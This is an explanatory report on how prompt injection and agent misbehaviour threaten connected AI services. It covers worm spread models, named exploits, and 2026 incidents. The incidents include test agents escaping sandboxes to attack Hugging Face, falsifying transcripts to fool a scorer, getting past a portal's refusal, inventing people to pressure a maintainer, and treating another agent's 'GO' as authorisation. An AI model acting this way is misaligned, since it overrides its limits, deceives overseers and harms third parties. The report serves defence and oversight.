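| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
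|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model reliably recognises one hostile email, sending it another 99 times achieves nothing, and the true chance of success is well below 63%. But an attacker who learns from each failure, as Nasr's team did, can do better than the formula predicts. David C recommends watching for failed attempts because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

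Even if 720 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 250 attacks would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Trajectory Labs used only 72 scenarios for its 720 attempts, so many of them were probably similar, and the result is less informative than 720 unrelated attacks would be.

The number of targets matters as much as the number of tries. If a criminal sends one hostile email to a million agents and 0.01% of them obey it, the criminal controls 100 agents. Many users would accept a risk of one in 10,000, but the company running the agents would have 100 victims among its users from a single email.

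### Why known losses are still small

Researchers have found serious flaws in many products. One of the best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. An attacker could send an email that later caused Copilot to leak data from the recipient's files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

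AI browsers had similar problems. Within days of Atlas's launch in October 2025, users demonstrated attacks on it, including one through the clipboard, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers also manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, according to a December article in Fortune (2025). Brave, a rival browser maker that had earlier disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

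Confirmed harm is much rarer. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet had millions of dollars stolen this way, and he repeats the remark in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025). He predicted a disaster for coding agents in 2026, comparing it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In August he was still waiting for it and hoping to be wrong.

The clearest real attack in Willison's 2026 notes hit Cline, a coding tool. Cline used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public, and a researcher found that the title of a report could make the agent run commands. An attacker could then tamper with files that another process reused, and so steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The company was slow to act on the researcher's warning, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version that installed OpenClaw, an open-source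 personal agent, on users' computers but did nothing worse.

Other harm came from giving a model too much power, without any hidden text. In June 2026 hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link new email addresses to the accounts. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, because the chatbot did what its user asked. Training the chatbot to resist hostile text in web pages wouldn't have helped, but David C's rule would have, since Meta would never let a stranger change the email address on someone else's account.

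Losses could be smaller than test results suggest, for several reasons. Tests usually put the hostile text where the model is certain to read it, while a criminal has to get it in front of the right agent at the right time. Because researchers report flaws privately, companies often fix them before criminals use them. Criminals also have other methods they know work, such as phishing people directly.

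Some losses may also go unnoticed. An agent that leaks a mailbox can still give its user a good summary of the day's messages, so the user has no reason to suspect a leak. If the stolen data turns up later, it may be impossible to tell how the thief got it.

Counting hostile text on the web doesn't measure the harm it does. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research that documents injected instructions on public web pages, but a page can carry such text for years without any agent obeying it. Some of it is meant for other systems, such as the screening software that job applicants try to impress with hidden lines in their CVs. A useful measure would include how many agents read each page and what they did next.

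The simplest explanation for the small losses is that few agents can do anything worth a criminal's effort. Suppose a criminal emails a million people, 1% of them have an agent that reads their mail and can send money, and one in a thousand of those agents obeys the email. The criminal gets 10 victims. If 30% of people had such an agent, the same email would get 300 victims, even if the models were no easier to fool. To keep the number at 10, developers would have to make their models 30 times harder to fool by the time that many people had agents.

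## Whether one failure can spread across connected services

A criminal who emails a million people can directly hijack at most a million agents. The attack could reach far more if each hijacked agent also sent the message to its user's contacts, whose own agents would then read it. Security researchers call something that copies itself from machine to machine a worm. One example is the Morris worm, which disrupted the internet in 1988. A prompt injection worm would be ordinary text that models follow and pass on.

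Services that depend on the same supplier can also fail together without any copying. Nikhil Kandpal of OpenAI said of the wider problem in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that as agents deal with more files, websites and other agents, "the blast radius also grows".

### Miessler's forecast

The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks the first big AI hack could be a worm of this kind. Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, sets out six premises:

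1. Open models, which anyone can run without a company's restrictions, match GPT-6 or Fable 5 by late 2026 or early 2027.
2. An attacker has spent months or years listing places where software reads incoming text, such as email addresses and web forms.
3. The attacker has held back because too few people had agents reading those inputs.
4. By late 2026 or early 2027, most likely targets have AI reading their email and texts.
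5. The attacker prepares several new injections that work on both the leading companies' models and open ones.
6. Each injection steals something and then sends itself to the victim's contacts.

If terabytes of private data suddenly appeared online, everyone would rush to change their passwords. An attacker could instead use a smaller number of stolen passwords without publishing anything, and victims might not notice for months.

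The forecast depends on how many agents read messages from strangers or friends, how often a message fools them, and how many can send mail on their own. It doesn't need all six premises. Nobody outside the attacker's circle can check whether target lists exist, but a worm could spread without one because each victim's address book supplies new targets. Better open models would make the attack cheaper, though people have already fooled leading models by hand.

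### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists ask how many new cases each case causes. For a worm that spreads by message, a simple estimate is

*R* = messages sent × share read by an agent × chance the text takes effect × chance the agent may send onward

As an invented example, suppose a hijacked agent sends 400 messages, agents read 5% of them, the text takes effect 2% of the time, and half of the affected agents can send mail without asking. Then *R*, the average number of new agents that each hijacked agent causes to spread the message, is 400 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2. Five cases lead to only one more, and the outbreak dies out. If agents read 50% of the messages, *R* is 2, and the number of new cases doubles every round. A tenfold increase in the use of agents can therefore increase the damage much more than tenfold.

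| Share of messages an agent reads | New cases per case | Total cases from one hijacked agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 24% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 50% | 2 | Keeps growing until it runs short of targets |

A worm outbreak starts to grow when agents read more than 25% of messages. Just below that share, a worm still dies out, so years without an outbreak are weak evidence that the next year will be safe.

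An attack sent to a big enough mailing list can do serious damage even when *R* is low. Suppose an attacker emails 10 million addresses, agents read 5% of the messages, and the attack works on 10,000 of those agents. With *R* at 0.2, forwarding adds only another 2,500. Miessler's stored lists would therefore matter most if he is wrong about the worm and agents rarely pass the attack on.

The chance that the text takes effect is the only factor with published measurements, which vary widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives a failure rate of 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct injections. If agents read half the messages, *R* is 3.8 at the higher rate and 0.05 at the lower one. These rates may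 be too high for a worm, because its text also has to make the agent copy it, which is harder than causing one bad action.

### What could stop it

Four common objections to the forecast each imply a lower value for one of the factors. The table starts from the example in which agents read half the messages.

| Change to the example | New cases per case |
|---|---|
| No change | 2 |
| Spam filters stop 90% of the messages | 0.2 |
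| Each account can send only 20 messages | 0.1 |
| Only 10% of affected agents may send without approval | 0.4 |
| The text works only on models behind 30% of agents | 0.6 |

Any one of these would end the outbreak, which is a good reason to doubt that a worm would spread as easily as Miessler fears. But each has a weakness. A spam filter can spot the same text coming from thousands of accounts, but the messages would come from real accounts that recipients know. An agent could also reword each copy, though a reworded instruction may stop working.

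A daily sending limit slows the spread and gives the provider time to act, but it doesn't cap the total. An account limited to 100 messages a day can still send 400 in four days if nobody notices.

Limits on the agent's own powers are more dependable. OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give because it expects some customers to lie. An agent that may write only to people its user has already emailed that week would have few chances to spread anything, even if a message fooled it.

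The formula assumes everyone has the average number of contacts, which makes outbreaks look less likely than they are. Suppose half of all people have 100 contacts and the other half have 700. The average is still 400, but someone with 700 contacts is seven times as likely to receive the worm, and then sends seven times as many copies. The average hijacked agent would have 625 contacts, and the outbreak would start to grow when agents read 16% of messages instead of 25%. But friends share many of the same contacts, so many copies would reach people who had already received one.

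The formula also leaves out time. If agents check their mail every three hours and *R* is 2, one case becomes about 500 within a day and about 2 million within two and a half days. A provider could keep the incident minor by reacting within a day, but a week would be too late. It could switch off automatic sending for all its users while it worked on fixing the model. In the quiet version of the attack, though, the provider might not know that anything was spreading.

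### From Morris II to Word documents

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit, a software company, built Morris II, the first well-known worm of this kind. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the work to March 2024. The worm spread between email assistants through text or images, stole details such as phone and card numbers, and sent spam. According to IBM's *Peneliti mengembangkan 'worm' AI berbahaya yang menargetkan sistem AI generatif*, the researchers tested it with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, but only in a controlled environment, not on a public email assistant.

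*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a later study, Prompt Infection, in which hostile instructions spread directly from one model to another in a group of agents. The paper also argues that giving such systems read access can be more dangerous than giving them write access, though security engineers usually assume the reverse. An agent that can only read a mailbox can't send email, but it can still pass on an infection if other agents read its summaries.

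Similar weaknesses then turned up in real products. Radware, a security company, found a flaw in ChatGPT that could have let a hostile email use the victim's inbox to spread. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

In June 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found prompt injections that made an agent copy them into its own emails and files. In one test, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that all of this happened in simulations and that each published example involved one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other. The examples show that a model can carry out the last step of Miessler's forecast, but they don't give a value for *R*.

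Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, produced the closest thing to a working worm in a mass-market product. He showed that a Word document with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot halve the financial figures in a new report and copy the instructions into it. The new report could then infect the next one, even after someone deleted the original, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

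Måløy's worm would spread much more slowly than one that sends email, because somebody has to draft a new document before the worm can copy itself. But it could last longer, because a company may reuse a template for years and nobody would see a burst of suspicious messages.

### One supplier, many victims

Attackers can also reach many people at once by tampering with something they all install. In the attack on the coding tool Cline, someone used stolen publishing credentials to send a tampered version straight to its users. No user had to infect another, so the formula for *R* doesn't apply. The number of victims depended on how many people installed the update before somebody noticed.

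To guard against this kind of attack on the software supply chain, *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, a warning from an administrator of the discussion site LessWrong, advises waiting a few days before installing new versions of software components. Waiting protects people only if somebody else installs the new version first and finds the problem. If everyone waited three days, the problem might be found three days later.

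A flaw in a shared platform has much the same effect. In September 2026 Zenity Labs, a security firm, disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, which Salesforce's business customers use to run agents. According to Cross, a stranger could fill in a sales enquiry form with hostile text, hijack the agent that read it and steal customer records. The stranger would have had to attack each company separately, but the same text could have worked on many of them.

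### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in early 2026, let agents read and answer one another's posts in public. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which can give an agent access to everything on its owner's computer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the site the first "agent ecology" to combine large scale with the messiness of the real world in *Import AI 443*. He compared it to a shared notepad and wondered whether agents could use it to influence newcomers, which a worm would also need to do to spread.

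*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Posts that tried to manipulate other agents got six times as much engagement as normal ones. Social engineering, which means persuading the target much as a con artist would, made up 31.9% of attacks, and prompt injection 3.7%. These are shares of attacks, so they reflect what attackers tried more than how often agents obeyed.

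The agents also had few real conversations. Zhang and colleagues classified 88.8% of comments as shallow and found that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal. This offers limited reassurance about worms, because even without conversation, a worm can spread if agents read a post and repeat it.

It is hard to know how many independent agents were on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and states that no humans took part, but far fewer agents wrote anything during the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites more sceptical press coverage, including one article that called the site "Peak AI Theater" and another that attributed its talk of an AI takeover to human trolls. If people wrote many of the posts, Moltbook is weaker evidence of how agents influence each other.

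Moltbook's best-documented security failure was a flaw in the site itself, not agents persuading each other. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) cites a 2 February Reuters report that Wiz, a security company, had found a "big security hole" in the site. Agents with different owners and different models all depended on this one website, and their owners couldn't control its security.

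### When two companies run most agents

Meta and OpenAI sent about 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded in October 2026. HUMAN sees only requests to the sites and apps it protects, although Sostav, a Russian trade publication, presents the figure as a share of agent requests on the internet. HUMAN's earlier figures show that a few products have dominated for more than a year, though not the same ones.

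| Month | Largest shares of agent requests recorded by HUMAN |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT nearly 90% |
| April 2026 | Comet 48%, Atlas 21%, Claude's Chrome extension 17% |
| August 2026 | Comet 41% |
| October 2026 | Muse 59%, OpenAI's products about 30% |

The July figure comes from HUMAN Security (2025), the April figures from its blog, and the later ones from Search Engine Journal. Comet had fallen to 3.6% by October. DataDome's September figures, reported by Pogorelec, differ in detail, with ChatGPT's cloud browser first and Muse at 33%. But those two products also sent most of the traffic in DataDome's category.

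A single flaw is more likely to be enough for an outbreak when one company runs a large share of agents. In the example where *R* is 2, suppose the text works on only one company's agents. If that company runs 60% of all agents, *R* is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. If five companies run 20% each, *R* is 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. Having five companies helps less if the same text works on several of their models, as often happened in the public competition on attacking agents.

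Counting traffic by company can also hide weaknesses that products share. In its second attempt to fix the Copilot problem, Microsoft switched the assistant to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, so Microsoft's office assistant and OpenAI's personal agent can have the same weakness. HUMAN's figures also cover visits to websites, while the spread of an email worm depends on whose agents read the mail.

But a large provider can also protect millions of people at once. It runs the agents on its own computers, so it can see the same strange message in many accounts, block it and update the model without asking users to do anything. If the same people ran their own copies of OpenClaw, nobody could see what was happening across all of them.

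### Finding flaws and fixing them

Many connected services are ordinary software with flaws that an attacker can exploit without fooling a model. OpenAI has acknowledged that in July its test agents got into other companies' systems, partly by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure. Language models are now good at finding such flaws, which helps both attackers and people trying to fix them.

The LessWrong administrator wrote *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* in April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found many previously unknown flaws. The administrator, a software engineer who doesn't claim to be a security professional, predicts that data breaches, supply-chain attacks, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft will get worse. They argue that better tools favour attackers at first because there are many defenders and an attacker often needs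 only one that has fallen behind.

LessWrong's small team, for example, had no immediate plans to audit the site's code because an audit still cost too much. A commenter replied that the main email providers were much better protected, could respond faster and had early access to models like Mythos. The commenter expected open models to catch up with the best private ones within about a year, so defenders may have only that long to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

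A worm that exploits software flaws could infect devices that don't have agents. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports on a cheap laboratory worm that used AI to make decisions human hackers normally make as it moved between devices. Experts disagreed about how alarming it was. *Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a forum post about a similar threat, recommends disconnecting power plants and water systems from the public internet. One reader objected that people who understand how the plants work should make that decision.

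Defenders can benefit from the same abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that, on its hardest test of direct injections, the new model failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also trains its models to resist text that copies itself, which is how a worm would spread.

A flaw may not be fixed quickly even after it is found. Måløy reported his Word worm to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft made a change in April that stopped his original wording but not a reworded version. It made a second fix on 14 July, and he had got past it by the next day. He published his findings 144 days after his report, when there was still no working fix (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). Salesforce, by contrast, had fixed all three Agentforce flaws by 19 August, about five weeks before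 Zenity Labs disclosed them.

These cases are too few to establish how fast companies usually repair such flaws, but they suggest that central providers can deliver a fix much faster than they can find one that works.

Even a working fix may not reach everyone. Måløy found another Copilot flaw that let a web page plant a false memory, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer automatically. But the fix for a third flaw, in Outlook, protects only organisations that have switched on a particular setting. To stop an outbreak from growing, a fix has to reach at least half of the vulnerable agents when *R* is 2, and at least three-quarters when *R* is 4. A company that runs its users' agents in the cloud can reach that many with one update, but the makers of OpenClaw have to persuade each owner to install the fix.

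## Whether people keep authority over what agents do

An agent can do damage even if nobody has given it hostile text. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers because they were trying to pass a test. No criminal or employee had told them to attack.

Some people think that as agents gain access to more of the internet, they will act so fast, across so many services, that nobody will have chosen what happens or be able to stop it in time. Others think people can keep authority over agents much as they do over employees and companies, by checking identities, setting limits, keeping records and holding somebody liable for harm.

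### Agents without an owner

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic run their personal agents on their own cloud computers, so the companies can switch the agents off. Anthropic's Clark points out in *Into the mist* that this kind of control disappears once openly available models are good enough to run such agents. The number of agents would then depend on how much computing power was available. He also expects large parts of the internet to fill with conversations between agents that people can't follow. People would need their own agents to translate, and would have to make sure those agents stayed loyal to them.

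*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post, describes how agents could spread without anyone's continued support. If a freely available agent earned slightly more than it cost to run, people would start huge numbers of them, and the most profitable might be the ones that run scams. Even if the police found the server behind one agent, copies could be running in other countries. The post puts the chance of something like this happening in the next few years at about 35%.

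Suppose an agent costs $100 a month to run and earns $110. If it spends all its profit on running copies of itself, the number of agents grows by 10% a month, and 1,000 agents become about 3,100 in a year. If it earns only $99, the agents die out unless somebody pays for them. The forecast therefore depends on whether agents earn slightly more or slightly less than they cost to run.

Readers of the post questioned that margin. One argued that a firm with cheaper computers and existing customers could do the same work for less, so a lone agent couldn't cover its costs. That seems right for honest work. Another worried more about scams and ransomware, because honest businesses won't compete for those opportunities. The first reader thought criminal gangs and hostile governments would crowd lone agents out of crime too, though people would then face the same crimes from those groups.

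A second forum post, *The Next Ecology*, doesn't assume that models will get smarter. Its author claims to be as good at hacking as OpenAI's agents, but unable to recruit and coordinate a hundred others around the clock as they can. The post concedes that a leading model needs roughly a million dollars' worth of computers, so an escaped one would have trouble finding somewhere to run. It expects that obstacle to shrink and models that copy themselves to appear by the end of 2027.

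### Agents with an owner

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to drivers. Training makes a driver safer, but roads also need traffic lights, speed limits and licence plates. The paper argues that developers should likewise build systems around agents as well as train the models.

Identity binding, the equivalent of a licence plate, links an agent's actions to a person or company that the law recognises. The name doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Other parts of the scheme would certify which tools an agent can use, let a person step in while it works, collect incident reports, and undo the agent's mistakes.

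Some of these would help much sooner than others. A company can add a way to interrupt or reverse its own agents' actions even if no other company does. An identifier is useful only if the services an agent visits can recognise it. Chan and colleagues also accept that a lack of safeguards may not deter people who mean harm.

The forum posts are mostly about agents that nobody is responsible for, while Chan and colleagues mostly discuss agents whose owners can be found. Both could be right about the agents they describe. But Chan and colleagues' view also depends on owners noticing what their agents are doing and acting in time.

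An owner's control over an agent depends on five things: who authorised an act, what limits applied, whether anyone saw it, whether anyone could stop or undo it, and who bears the loss if it goes wrong. When a patient phones the dentist to move an appointment, the patient decides, acts, hears the result and pays any cancellation fee. When an agent does it, the patient gives the instruction, the agent's maker sets most of the limits, and the dentist sees only a changed booking. As an agent connects to more services, control is divided among more organisations, and it gets harder for any of them to see everything that happened.

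### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, taking full control of at least one of its servers and obtaining some private data.

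OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get past.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage in early July, security staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise what the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July,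 and the agents had a new board the next day.

The attackers got into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

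In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to tell the users the agent had contacted. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls what the agent did "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

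In the Medicare incident, an OpenAI agent had a much more ordinary task, looking for figures on Australian medical spending during training in June. A government statistics portal refused its request, but the agent got around the refusal and opened files that weren't public, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal holds totals, not patients' records.

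*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI learned of it in August and told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency that runs the portal took five more days to tell the national cyber security centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too. The government set up a task force to investigate.

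The fourth case came from ordinary use. In February an agent running on OpenClaw submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a person behind each contribution. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote about the attack publicly. The agent posted an apology, and its anonymous operator later said they had not told it to write the attack, a claim outsiders couldn't check.

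| Incident | Setting | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days from break-in to OpenAI's alert |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | Test | AISI's security team | 3 days, then an hour to stop |
| Medicare portal, June | Training | OpenAI | 84 days until it told Australia |
| Matplotlib maintainer, February | Ordinary use | The target | Very soon, because the attack was public |

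### Who authorised the act

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that its task didn't cover running code on another company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though no person had approved anything. Connecting agents to each other makes this fault more dangerous, because an agent that exchanges messages with many others has more chances to receive one that looks like permission.

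Some agents read the message board and refused to join the attack. But in its main wave, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them.

The usual remedy is to have a person review and approve what agents do, as ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, advises. But Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that approval is a weak check. At the rates in that experiment, the paid testers alone would let through 864 of 1,000 clearly dangerous commands. They would add very little protection if Claude Code's automatic reviewer checked the commands first. The reviewer would miss 110, and the testers would refuse about 15 of those, assuming they were no better or worse at judging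 them.

People can be much better reviewers than that. The maintainer in AISI's incident was judging a single proposal as an outsider with good reason to be suspicious, whereas Claude Code's testers were approving a long series of requests from a tool they had chosen to use. This suggests that agents should ask rarely and only about things that matter, or that someone other than the user should review their requests.

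AP2, the payment protocol mentioned earlier, is meant to provide evidence of approval. Its basic record is a mandate, a digitally signed statement in which any change can be detected.

1. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs a mandate for those exact items at that price.
2. If the user won't be present, they sign the conditions in advance, such as "two concert tickets, no more than $150 in total, this week".
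3. The agent passes the mandate on with the order, so that the shop and the payment company can check the purchase against it.
4. If there is a dispute, both sides can look at what the user signed.

Mandates work best for clear breaches. If the agent pays $190 for the tickets, the record shows that it exceeded its authority, but if it pays $140 for seats behind a pillar, the record shows only that the user allowed a purchase like that. A signature also can't show that the user read what they signed, so a basket mandate has the same weakness as any other approval request. Most of what an agent does, such as sending email or changing files, involves no payment.

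### What limits applied

OpenAI's test agents ran without many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do. AISI also switched off the developers' filters and deliberately gave its agents internet access. It hadn't told the agents not to deceive real people, because nobody had thought that necessary with models trained to behave well.

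In both cases, limits that had been good enough for earlier models were inadequate for newer ones. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI describes a newer model that often kept looking for ways around a restriction when its predecessors would have stopped and returned to the user. A limit that depends on the agent giving up can therefore fail when the company upgrades the model, even if nobody changes any settings.

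A spending cap is more dependable, because the card company can refuse a payment whatever the agent does. A cap of $50 per purchase still allows a loss of $1,000 over 20 purchases, so the user also needs a monthly cap. A monthly cap of $200 limits each person's loss to that amount, but a fault that affected a million agents could still cost $200 million. Spending caps also don't stop an agent from sending a rude email to an employer or deleting a folder.

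Agents with no access to money can still use other people's resources. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times while looking for answers to their tasks. Nobody had set a limit on the number of requests, probably because nobody had imagined that agents would do this.

### Whether anyone saw it

OpenAI could read its agents' actions and written reasoning, but nobody was looking closely enough. Its software for flagging signs of misbehaviour in models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

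The attack took days to develop, and staff had seen warning signs weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. This is evidence against the idea that agents act too fast for people to respond. Their speed still made the delay much more damaging, since each day of inattention gave hundreds of agents another day to share what they had learned.

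Records are also less reliable if the agent can change them. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they checked misreported some of the agent's actions on a small scale. The agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people, but anyone investigating later would have read the same false record. The obvious remedy is to keep the log where the agent can't access it.

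Services that agents visit usually see much less than the agents' makers do. With signed requests under Web Bot Auth, a site can identify which company runs an agent, but not whose instructions it is following. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find out after something has gone wrong. The site shows the agent distinctive text, called a canary, and the agent's maker searches its records for the account that received it. The site never learns who its ordinary visitors are, and agents don't have to register in advance.

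In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. The paper also describes a version based on meaning rather than exact words, which an owner can't filter out without making the agent worse at its job. But the method depends on someone holding the records, and when a person runs an open model on their own computer, there is no company to ask. It would therefore miss the agents that most worry Clark and the forum posters.

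Identifying an agent's owner isn't enough if the owner doesn't disclose what happened. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least ten days before it told Australia. When moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents were using to communicate, one agent helped the others carry on, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers who uncovered the activity think OpenAI knew about it, because it stopped after visits from people with apparent links to the company. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose it.

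The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack had limits as well. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read over a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

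METR has since listed 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents did something their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test or falsified their results. It wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

### Whether anyone could stop or undo it

AISI's record shows that people can stop agents quickly when they own the computers and recognise the danger. In June, the people on call at OpenAI needed a reason to stop a test. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity that triggered any of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

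Half an hour is short compared with the time the July attack took to develop. The agents averaged very roughly 600 messages and files an hour, so a response within 30 minutes of the first alarm would have allowed about 300 instead of 70,000. That would still be too slow to stop a single irreversible act, such as publishing private data. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would leave the decision to another program instead of a person.

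OpenAI has twice stopped its agents on a larger scale. It paused some research use of its leading models straight after the July incident. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

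During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. METR and Redwood had separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed everything they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked this.

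The pause shows that a company can stop its most capable agents and accept the disruption. Stopping was easier because the work was internal (training and OpenAI's own use of the models), so few customers would have noticed. Switching off a personal agent that millions of people rely on to pay bills would itself cause harm, and the company would probably hesitate longer.

Undoing an agent's actions is usually harder than stopping the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which work well inside one company, where a firm can restore yesterday's version of a payroll file. Rollbacks are harder when an agent acts across several organizations. If it cancels a flight, books a train and emails a client about the new arrival time, the airline may already have sold the seat, the train ticket may be nonrefundable, and the client has read the email. Each new service an agent can use adds its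 own rules about which actions can be reversed.

ASD (2026) advises organisations to make sure they can review and, where necessary, reverse what agents do. An individual can apply this by letting an agent act alone only where a mistake is easy to reverse. That usually allows an agent to move a dental appointment, but it rules out sending money to a stranger.

### Who pays

An agent can't pay for the harm it does, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. In the United States, a federal law from 2000 allows software to form a contract, as long as its action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. This works well when a user asks for a ticket and gets one, but the law doesn't settle when a mistaken purchase counts as the user's act.

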